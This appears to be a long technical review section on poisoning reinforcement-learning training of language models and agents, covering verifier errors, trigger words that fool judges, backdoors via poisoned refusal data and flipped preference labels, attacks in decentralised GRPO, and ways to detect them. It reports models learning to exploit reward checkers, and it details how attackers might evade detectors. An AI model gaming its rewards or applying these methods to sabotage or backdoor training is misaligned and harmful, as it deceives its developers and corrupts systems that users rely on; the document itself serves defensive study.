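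Real verifiers are usually far from the threshold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In that test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. Flipping a share f of a verifier's rewards at random multiplies its J by 1 − 2f, so an attacker would have to flip half of them to stop learning with either verifier.

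### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight answers per problem and trained for 1,410 updates. They falsified the test results at random and ran each condition five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

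| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changed at zero, as predicted. Training stopped while the models with a J of 0.3 were still well behind, so the results don't show whether they would eventually have caught up or plateaued. Rad and colleagues leave this question open.

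At J = 0.3, wrongly accepted answers did more harm than wrongly rejected ones. The formula predicts this for hard problems. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, σ is 0.19 when all the errors are rejections and 0.44 when they are all acceptances, so the same J gives a stronger push in the first case. (The difference should be smaller with only eight answers per problem, because many groups then earn no reward at all.)

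Under the formula, a J as close to zero as −0.1 should cause a slow decline, but the model lost nearly all its ability in the time a model trained with fully correct rewards took to gain 8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the system cut off and scored as 0. This would have lowered J further.

An attacker who can recognise right answers would need far fewer false rewards than random errors do. Suppose the model gets 128 of 1,000 answers right. If the attacker rejects all 128, TPR and FPR are both 0 and the model learns nothing, although 87% of the rewards are true. If the attacker also accepts 87 of the wrong answers, J falls to −0.1 with 215 false rewards in total. In the J = −0.1 run, random errors falsified about 590 of every 1,000 rewards at the start. Rad and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

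### Random flips in other models

Most tests on other models fit the threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing. Part of the rise at 40% probably came from the model learning to format its answers as the checker requires.

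In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found a similar pattern on short Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B on groups of 16 answers per problem, sometimes reversed all the test results in a group, and drew new errors each time a problem came up. Average scores over two late evaluations fell by less than 1 point with up to 20% of groups reversed and by about 2 points with 30%. The models' best scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%.

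Even at 50%, the best score was 0.60, above the untrained model's 0.49. The formula predicts no progress at that level, but Plesner and colleagues also penalised answers without a proper code block and never falsified that penalty, so the model could still learn the required format.

They caution that their results don't establish a general tolerance. At 20%, for instance, the loss could be as large as 2.9 points given the uncertainty between runs. All the tests also used the same 90 problems.

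The distribution of errors also mattered. With J at 0.8 in both cases, reversing the verifier's verdicts on 10% of whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score by about 1 point, while reversing them on 10% of individual answers lowered it by almost 4, though only two runs tested individual answers. Suppose the model gets all 16 answers in a group right. If the verifier rejects all of them, their rewards are equal and the group doesn't change the model. If it rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get 0.26 each. When 10% of answers are reversed at random, about four in five such groups contain at least one false rejection. These penalties fall on random answers and largely cancel out over time, but they add noise to training.

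Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception to the threshold. It collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on only 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the model should have learned more slowly but not collapsed. The false rewards may not have been the only cause. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on correct rewards, its score peaked at 0.66 and then fell to 0.51. They used a different task and algorithm, but a model that gets worse even on correct rewards can tolerate few false ones.

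Many systems add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that the model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that this balance depends on J. Random errors can therefore lower the final accuracy no matter how long training lasts. The penalty also prevents complete collapse when J is negative, but it can't make the model learn the task. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues, who used such a penalty, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, depending on the model.

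### Errors in the answer key

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to contradict the results on random flips. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys were all wrong, using the model's own mistakes from an earlier dataset as the keys. Before training, they checked the keys with GPT-5 and by hand and found that 16.4% were actually right, because some problems had several valid answers and the original checker had missed equivalent forms. Removing these left 12,769 problems.

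The model trained on wrong answer keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Five algorithms meant to improve GRPO, including one that was given the true error rate, didn't recover the lost points when half the keys were wrong.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the results on random flips by looking at the kind of error. When Plesner and colleagues reversed a group's rewards, the model would probably get correct rewards the next time it saw the problem. A wrong answer key gives the same false reward every time. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, and the key lists a wrong answer that the model gives 20% of the time. The verifier accepts none of the right answers and 20/70 of the wrong ones, so J is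 −0.29 for that problem, and more training on it strengthens the mistake.

A wrong answer key taken from the model's own mistakes is particularly harmful because the model is likely to produce the same answer again. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on average with the wrong keys than with the correct ones.

As a description of a denial of service, though, the word "destructive" in their title is too strong. Even with every key wrong, the model was more accurate on a single attempt than before training, presumably because it had learned the answer format. With several attempts per problem, it did worse than the untrained model. Random keys did more damage, leaving accuracy 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's. This is another exception to the threshold, because a random key almost never matches any answer, so J is close to 0. The damage may occur because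 an accidental match is the only reward in its group and therefore causes a large update.

Human errors had effects of a similar size. Zhu and Kang corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for training models to write database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored 6 to 12 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Persistent errors can also be fairly harmless if the model cannot exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete program tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. They conclude that an error's effect depends more on whether the model can learn to cause it than on how often it occurs. The evidence for this is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

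### Gains from random rewards

The J threshold implies that a model can't learn from rewards that have nothing to do with its answers. Yet Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- GRPO limits how far each update can change a word's probability. This limit may strengthen habits the model already has, such as working through problems in a style that resembles code.
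- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
- Strong models may gain from random rewards for some other reason. Supporters of this view calculate that the limit on updates has too small an effect, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family.

Zhu and Kang found correct answers among the "wrong" keys, which weakens a related claim that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones. Their finding can't explain the gain from random rewards, which don't use a key.

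The gains were small or negative on Llama and OLMo models, and even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on a 2025 competition. The random rewards therefore probably brought out or refined abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new mathematics. If an attacker replaced every reward with a random one, the model's score on a familiar test might still rise.

### Errors the model can trigger

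The most damaging errors in these studies come from fixed rules that accept wrong answers with some feature the model can easily produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such rules to a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows how often two models answered correctly after up to 500 training steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, got 16.2%.

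| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
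| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Wrong rejections mostly delayed training, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector.

The results for "python" don't fit the J threshold. This verifier accepted every right answer, so TPR was 1 and J could never fall below 0. According to the formula, the worst outcome was no learning, but both models ended far below their starting accuracy. The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a false reward, but here some wrong answers always earned one, and the model could learn to write those.

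Early in training, an ordinary answer receives a reward about one time in five, while an answer containing the trigger word always receives one, so the model learns to use the trigger more often. Once every answer contains it, all rewards in a group are 1, every advantage is 0, and the model stops learning.

The final accuracy depends on what the model does when it uses the trigger. With "Certainly", the model opened its answer with the word and then solved the problem as usual. It kept whatever skill it had gained before the rewards became equal, and training plateaued. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, and training converged to a bad policy that earned nearly perfect recorded rewards.

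Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage: the average advantage, under correct rewards, of the answers that contain it. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
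| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "reason step by" appeared in the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions without answering. The equally unhelpful "let me verify" did almost no harm, probably because it was rarer and the model learned to solve the problems before the phrase became common. Rewarding "python" also had no effect on an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word. An attacker would therefore need a trigger that the model already uses fairly often and that appears alongside bad answers.

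Error rates measured before training are a poor guide to this danger. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right number, it made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse. Rewarding those answers probably taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

The trigger also has to work almost every time. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, the models didn't fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered. At 50%, they ignored the trigger. This fits the rewards, because a model that learns to solve the sums can earn about 0.9 per answer, which is more than the average of 0.8 or 0.5 from an unreliable trigger but less than the 1 from a trigger that always works.

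When a correct verifier was used at every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse with "python" required correct rewards at every second step. In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

An attacker who could add one such rule to a verifier would have little left to do. However, the attack would be easier to notice than the penalties that ruined robot controllers. Those agents learned to avoid the false rewards, but a language model learns to earn them, so nearly every answer eventually receives one.

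### Judges that accept empty answers

Real judge models have triggers that nobody added on purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic opening phrases made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94.26% of the outputs of the model being trained became the phrase "Thought Process:" with no solution. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

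These failures were accidental, but they had the same effect as a successful denial-of-service attack, since the model no longer answers questions. An attacker who can influence which judge a team uses could cause the same failure without falsifying any rewards. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B reached 0.87 on the programming problems with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.90 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. The researchers ran each judge once and didn't establish what the model was exploiting.

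Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which retraining the judge on known triggers prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Untrusted machines in decentralised GRPO

In decentralised GRPO, machines with different owners write answers and send them to each other as text. Each machine then calculates the rewards itself and updates its own copy of the model. This gives an attacker less control over rewards than in federated learning, because a malicious machine can't claim a reward for a wrong answer.

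A malicious machine can send correct answers that contain something harmful. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with four machines, one of them malicious, training models of 1.5 billion parameters. The malicious machine added the phrase "All hail to the thief" to correct solutions of school mathematics problems. Because these solutions were correct, they received the full reward, and GRPO reinforced every word in them, including the added phrase. Within 40 rounds, almost all of the honest machines' answers contained it.

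The same method led the honest models to use 2 + 2 = 5 in about 90% of the relevant calculations. In programming tasks, it made more than half of their solutions import a software library that the attacker could control. These attacks plant behaviour the attacker has chosen and depend on training working well. Blagoev and colleagues require that the attack not lower the model's reward.

They call one of their attacks denial of service, but it doesn't stop the model from learning either. The attacker generated 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. The honest models' answers more than doubled in length, which makes the finished model slow and expensive to run. One of their two defences checks how probable an answer's words are, and the other uses a judge to filter answers. These defences stopped the other attacks but not this one, because a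 long correct answer looks legitimate. A limit on answer length would contain this attack.

An attacker who wanted to stop learning in this system would have fewer options. If the malicious machine writes all the answers to its own share of the questions, it could make every answer wrong. The rewards would then all be 0, so the other machines would learn nothing from a quarter of the questions, which should delay learning. It could also send nonsense followed by the right answer. But an honest model that copied this style would usually get the answer wrong, and the verifier's rewards would discourage the habit. Blagoev and colleagues tried neither approach as a way to stop learning.

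### Flipped preference labels

Many tasks, such as writing a polite reply, have no answer that a program can check. For these tasks, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on these comparisons. In one common method, they train a reward model to predict the preferences and then use reinforcement learning to maximise its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to favour the preferred answers. An attacker who can edit the dataset can swap the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs.

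Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate which labels to flip to make DPO learn a chosen policy. They study simple policies that score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, m the current policy's margin in favour of the preferred answer, relative to a reference policy, and β a constant. With s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the pair contributes this gradient to the training loss:

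−β s(−βm) v

A flip changes the sign of both v and m, so the contribution becomes β s(βm) v. Since s(βm) + s(−βm) = 1, each flip adds a known amount, βv, to the gradient, whatever the current weights are. The attacker looks for the smallest set of flips that together cancel the gradient at the chosen policy, which makes that policy the solution of the training problem.

Like the attack on support vector machines, this attack relies on training reaching an exact optimum. It is a targeted attack that makes training converge on a policy the attacker chooses, so it denies service only if that policy is useless. The exact result also depends on the features staying fixed. In a full language model they change during training, so the effect of a flip changes too.

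Flipped labels can also help to plant a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned two stages of training in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the first, 2% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests contained a trigger phrase and a harmful reply. Reinforcement learning with an unpoisoned reward model almost eliminated the resulting backdoor, and flipping 5% of the reward model's training pairs did not create one by itself. Together, the two attacks made the models comply with harmful requests that contained the phrase. The attacker wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so this too is the opposite of a denial of service.

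None of these experiments tested an attacker who flips labels just to make the model useless. An attacker who flips labels at random would probably have to flip about half of the pairs, as with random rewards, because below that level most labels are still correct. An attacker who chooses which pairs to flip might do as much damage with fewer flips.

One defence would also cover such an attacker. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the fact that a flip reverses the direction of βv without changing its size, so the defender can calculate how much each pair could matter without knowing which labels are false. If the attacker can flip at most K labels, the defender removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect, or gives them less weight. For the simple policies, this limits how far any K flips can move the result,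 whatever the attacker's aim. However, the defender may discard genuine comparisons between very different answers, which can bias training even without an attack.

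## How a failed run is noticed and traced to an attack

A team whose agent performs badly must first check whether learning has failed, using a measure of performance that the attacker can't alter. It must then find the cause, which is harder because training runs also fail in the same ways without an attack.

### When the training curve is false too

According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, availability poisoning usually does enough damage to show up in standard performance metrics, such as accuracy. NIST adds that discovering the damage during testing or deployment may be undesirable, so many defences try to stop the poisoning during training.

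Monitoring works well for a classifier whose owner keeps a separate test set with correct labels. But in reinforcement learning, the usual metric is the training curve, which plots the recorded return of each episode, so an attacker who falsifies rewards also falsifies the curve.

| What the attacker does | What the recorded return does |
|---|---|
| Alters observations but not the score | Falls along with the true return |
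| Deducts reward for good actions | Stays low, as in a run that never learned |
| Adds reward for bad actions | Rises while the true return falls |
| Delivers genuine rewards late | Stays low, with a total close to the true one |

Of these four attacks, only adding reward for bad actions hides the failure. The other three produce a visibly poor training curve, but an ordinary failed run does too.

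To check whether the policy itself has failed, the team stops updating it, runs it in an untampered copy of the environment, and calculates the rewards on a machine the attacker can't reach. The team then repeats the evaluation with the agent's usual inputs. If the agent does well on clean observations and badly on its usual ones, the policy is intact and something is disturbing the inputs. If it does badly on both, the policy is poor.

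The evaluation also needs enough episodes. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, its measured success rate over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to clearly detect a drop to 40%, but not to distinguish a drop to 55% from random variation.

### A second reward for language models

For language models, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting an oracle reward, which comes from a trusted checker, alongside the reward used in training. Two runs they describe, neither of them attacked, show why. In one, the model's most common answer to each question served as the answer key, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the recorded reward kept rising. In the other, the share of right answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the recorded reward again rose.

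Average accuracy can hide damage too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%. Their single-attempt accuracy still stayed flat or rose, presumably because they solved the remaining problems more reliably. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend also measuring how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts.

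The second reward has to be harder to fool than the first. In one experiment, models trained against a reasoning judge learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure true quality. A program that checks answers for an exact match, or a person who reads a sample of the answers, would be safer.

### Why a delay is hard to see

Even a perfect evaluation at the end of training can miss a delay in learning, because by then the agent has a good policy. To detect the delay, the team has to compare the speed of learning with earlier runs, but that speed also varies between runs that weren't attacked.

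Suppose honest runs take an average of 1 million steps to reach a target score, with a standard deviation of 200,000, and an attack adds 200,000 steps. A typical attacked run is then slower than 84% of honest runs, which is not unusual enough to raise suspicion. Five attacked runs would typically average 2.2 standard errors above the honest mean, and five honest runs would average that many steps or more only about once in 80 tries. A team that trains a large language model once, with new data and new settings, has no comparable earlier runs to check it against.

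### Early signs in language-model training

A language-model run often changes visibly before its accuracy collapses, and answer length is the easiest sign to monitor. Models that learn to exploit a weak judge may end up giving empty answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a milder case of shortening, where training on very hard problems taught models to skip the working and state only an answer. GRPO reinforces this shortcut because an answer that is correct by chance earns the full reward.

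Answer length can also change in the opposite direction, as it probably did in the programming model that collapsed when most of its rewards were wrong. A sudden change in either direction is worth investigating, although shorter answers may simply be better.

Another sign is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. When models in the same paper were trained on one problem at a time, the reward on a hard problem rose, in a typical case, only after the model had moved much further from its starting point than for an easy or medium one. The most harmful hard problems often caused a collapse only after their effects had built up, so a fast-growing divergence could give useful warning.

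Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found a more specific sign. Training systems usually reuse a batch of answers for a few updates, often four. Tian and colleagues reused each batch for 1,024. For every token (a word or part of a word), they calculated

ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

The ratio of a token's current probability to its earlier probability starts at 1. For answers that scored below their group's average, the mean ratio stayed close to 1 in stable runs and dropped sharply in runs that collapsed. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00005 has a ratio of 0.0001, the level at which an answer was considered dangerous to learn from.

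Excluding the tokens after these very unlikely ones from training prevented the collapse, but excluding the unlikely tokens themselves did not. Once the model is very unlikely to write the beginning of an answer, updates on the rest train it on text it would no longer produce.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, have another warning sign, a growing mismatch between two sets of token probabilities. Most systems generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that this mismatch kept growing in a 30-billion-parameter model, even though both programs received the same weights at every step. Correcting the training objective for the mismatch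 slowed its growth and improved accuracy.

Dong and colleagues also mention unusual entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, and unusually large or small gradients. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy as a sign that training is going well. It often falls as a model becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

Language models can also look for problems in other models' transcripts. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which a model had learned to exploit the judge's biases. Another detector looked for cheating by coding agents. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the detector compared ten attempts at once. For subtler kinds of cheating, the score was between 0 and 0.4.

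These signs can help a team stop a run before it wastes more computing time. But the studies of divergence, token ratios and program mismatch don't provide an alarm with known rates of misses and false alarms. None of the runs in those studies was attacked, so a team can't use the signs to tell an attack from an accident.

### Failures without an attacker

Chance alone can decide whether a run succeeds. Teams usually repeat an experiment with different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. In the study of a vulnerable judge, five of ten runs collapsed, although the runs differed only in their seeds.

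A single setting can also make training stall or collapse. GRPO normally ignores updates that would move a token's probability ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Tian and colleagues, who reused their batches heavily, found that this range made training plateau at a lower accuracy. A range of 0 to 5 led to fast early learning and then a collapse. An investigator could easily mistake either result for sabotage.

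Stricter settings aren't always safer. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, ignoring more of the updates made the mismatch between the two programs grow faster.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compared single training problems, with all rewards following the normal rules. Some hard problems improved the model, but many made it sharply worse, sometimes worse than before training. An attacker who could choose the training problems might therefore do damage without falsifying any rewards, though the paper doesn't test this.

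Sensors and software can also produce false rewards by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an agent that prefers states where a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward, although the true reward there is small. The result looks the same as convergence to a bad policy under an attack.

### Five failures out of five

Repeating a run can rule out bad luck. Suppose 20% of honest runs fail, and each fails independently of the others. A single failure then means little. The probability that five out of five fail by chance is

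0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. The team can safely conclude that something is wrong with its training, but not that anyone attacked it, because a bug could also make every run fail.

Suppose that before the first run, the team put the probability of an attack at 1% and of a serious bug at 10%, and that either would make every run fail. The table shows how these probabilities change.

| Explanation | Before any run | After one failure | After five failures |
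|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bug | 10% | 35% | 91% |
| Bad luck | – | 62% | 0.3% |

Five failures make an attack nine times as likely as before, but a bug is still ten times as likely as an attack. More failures won't change that ratio, because they are equally likely whether the cause is a bug or an attack.

The calculation also depends on the 20% figure, which the team has to estimate. If 4 of its 20 earlier runs failed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 44%. The probability of five failures out of five would then be 0.016, about 50 times the 0.00032 calculated from a 20% rate. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Five runs on the same overheating computer, or with the same faulty version of a library, are closer to one test than to five because they can all fail for the same reason.

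### Finding the faulty part

To tell an attack from a bug, the team can rerun the same code with the same settings on an isolated machine, using fresh copies of the environment and the reward program. If five runs fail on the original system and five succeed on the isolated one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Only one of the 252 ways to split the ten runs evenly between the two systems puts all five failures on the original.

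If the isolated runs succeed, the fault lies in something that only the original runs used, such as a camera, a reward server or a scheduler. The team can then reconnect these parts one at a time until the failure returns. If the isolated runs fail too, the cause is probably in the code, the settings or the stored data. An attack is still possible, because an intruder could have edited any of these.

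Logs can narrow the search further. If the system stores each raw state and action, the team can recompute the rewards with a trusted copy of the reward program and compare them with those the agent received. Different values suggest that something changed the rewards on their way to the agent. Correct values at the wrong steps suggest a delay, which time stamps would help confirm. To detect altered observations, the team has to store each image both as it left the camera and as it reached the agent.

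The team doesn't have to recalculate every reward. If the attacker has falsified a share f of them, a random check of n rewards finds at least one false value with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The attacker who kept simulated Hopper robots from learning could falsify up to 2% of 600,000 rewards. If the attacker falsified that many, checking 150 rewards would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false reward. If only 0.1% were false, reaching the same chance would require checking about 3,000.

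Rerunning the reward program to look for mismatches works best when the program always gives the same output for the same input. A judge model may score the same answer differently each time even if nobody has tampered with it, so a few mismatches would not prove an attack. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that sent about 10% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker to a small second model, to estimate how often those rejections were wrong. The estimate was meant for correcting the training, but a sudden rise in it could also reveal tampering. The team would have to check accepted answers too, because wrong acceptances usually do more harm than wrong rejections.

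Replaying the logs also has limits. If a false GPS signal produced a false position, the trusted program will calculate the same false reward from it. An attacker who can edit the logs can make the logged and recalculated rewards match, so the team needs to store the logs on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. None of the defence papers discussed here measures how reliably replay exposes a poisoned run.

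Even a clear mismatch in rewards doesn't prove an attack, because a programming error such as a misplaced boundary can shift rewards in the same way. Evidence of an attack has to come from ordinary security work, such as checking records of who logged in and which files changed. NIST also recommends recording where data came from and using integrity checks to show that nobody has altered it since.

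### Removing suspect data

Most methods for cleaning training data come from work on classifiers. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which caught every dictionary email in the attack on SpamBayes, trains the classifier with and without each new example and rejects the example if adding it lowers accuracy. NIST lists other methods, including one that trains several models on different parts of the data and uses their votes to identify abnormal examples. Others use clustering or look for outliers.

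RONI worked on the dictionary emails because each one did measurable harm. An attacker can avoid detection by spreading the damage over many examples. If the check uses 200 test messages, the smallest change in accuracy it can measure is 0.5 percentage points. A hundred poisoned examples that each lower accuracy by 0.05 points could all pass, for a combined loss of 5 points.

Outlier filters have a similar weakness, because an attacker who knows about it can keep the false data close to the real data. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) concludes from earlier studies that sanitisation, trusted data points and robust estimation can stop some attacks but generally remain vulnerable to poisoning.

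A filter can help the attacker. When Hu and colleagues discarded the world-model records with the largest prediction errors, the walking humanoid's average score fell from 521 to 183 in one comparison, although scores varied widely both with and without the filter.

Filtering is even harder in reinforcement learning because the most valuable data are often unusual. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 episodes, earning a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. That reward of 1 is almost 32 standard deviations above the average. A filter that rejects everything beyond two standard deviations would discard the only record from which the agent could learn the task, and training would fail.

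Measuring the effect of each record, as RONI does, is also impractical. A DQN may collect millions of records, and testing even one of them would take many training runs.

### Statistical tests on rewards

Few papers study defences against reward poisoning specifically. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite only three in their 2026 summary of the field.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, tested a simple filter on a simulated radio network. Their agent controlled a transmitter and a panel that redirects radio signals, and earned rewards for higher data rates. The attacker waited until the agent was doing well, then flipped the sign of its rewards or multiplied them by a number below 1. The filter works in three steps:

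1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the first ten rewards, which must be honest.
2. Limit each new reward to between −2 and 2.
3. Discard it if it is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean of recent accepted rewards.

Under the sign-flipping attack, the undefended agent converged to a poor policy, while the defended agent kept a higher and more stable data rate. Tashman and Cherkaoui averaged the results over ten seeds, but they don't report how many false rewards the filter missed or how many genuine ones it discarded. If genuine rewards are normally distributed, the filter discards about 5% of them with a limit of two standard deviations and 32% with a limit of one.

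Their tests of the filter don't include the attack that multiplies rewards by a number below 1, which would be harder to catch. Suppose honest rewards average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the filter accepts values from 0.6 to 1.4. It rejects a reward flipped to −1.0 but accepts one reduced to 0.7. Each accepted false reward also lowers the mean, so the attacker can go a little lower next time. In one of their comparisons without the filter, reducing rewards harmed learning more than flipping them did.

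In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bouhaddi and Adi propose training an agent in several environments and measuring how much its rewards vary across them. A high enough ratio of this variance to the variance expected without an attack indicates poisoning. For example, if the expected rewards in four environments are 10, 12, 9 and 11, the expected variance is 1.67. If an attacker reduces the 10 to 2, the variance rises to 20.3, which is about 12 times the expected value.

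If the attacker instead deducts 8 from the rewards in all four environments, the variance doesn't change and the ratio stays at 1, so the test misses the attack. Bouhaddi and Adi exclude this case by assuming that no attacker can poison every environment. The test also requires the team to know the expected honest rewards, and comparing the observed rewards directly with the expected ones would reveal both attacks. Bouhaddi and Adi give no detection or false-alarm rates.

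### Detectors with measured error rates

The detector that Hu and colleagues tried on poisoned world-model data compares each recorded next state with the prediction of a clean reference model and adds up the unusually large errors:

S = max(0, previous S + error − normal error − allowance)

Suppose the normal error is 0.30 and the allowance is 0.05. Three errors in a row of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.43 raise the sum S from 0 to 0.07, then 0.13, then 0.21, even though no single error looks alarming. The detector flags a sequence if S exceeds a threshold, which Hu and colleagues set to flag about 5% of clean sequences.

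*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports similar tests of four detectors on poisoned preference data for image generators. The data consist of pairs of images, with one image in each pair marked as better. Two detectors used a reward model to look for preferred images that scored low or scored lower than the rejected ones. The other two looked for preferred images with unusual visual features.

| What the detector examined | Attack | Poisoned items flagged | Clean items flagged |
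|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors, robot pushing task | Crude | 40% | 6% |
| Prediction errors, robot pushing task | Stealthy | 8% | 6% |
| Prediction errors, walking humanoid | Stealthy | 10% | 10% |
| Reward of the preferred image | False preferences | 8.6% | 5% |
| Reward difference within the pair | False preferences | 4.5% | 5% |
| Image features, distance from the average | False preferences | 23.8% | 5% |
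| Image features, isolation forest | False preferences | 2.6% | 5% |

Several of these detectors did about as badly as random guessing, which would flag the same share of poisoned and clean items. The isolation forest, which looks for items that are easy to separate from the rest, did worse.

Even the better rates are hard to use in practice. Suppose 300 of 10,000 image pairs are poisoned. The detector based on the preferred image's reward would flag 26 of them along with 485 clean pairs, so about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. Removing every flagged pair would still leave 274 poisoned pairs in the data.

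Checking the finished model can reveal a problem even when the poisoned data looked normal. On the pushing task, the world model's average prediction error during use rose from 8.0% to 17.1% after stealthy poisoning. On the humanoid, it rose only from 9.2% to 11.0%. This check happens after the damage is done, and the error alone doesn't reveal the cause.

Neither set of experiments tested a detector on the rewards of an agent that learns by acting, or on the delayed rewards that ruined the Pong agents. Sequence tests might work on such rewards, but Hu and colleagues' results with their own sequence test suggest that an attacker who knows about the test can often stay below its threshold.

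### Returning to a clean state

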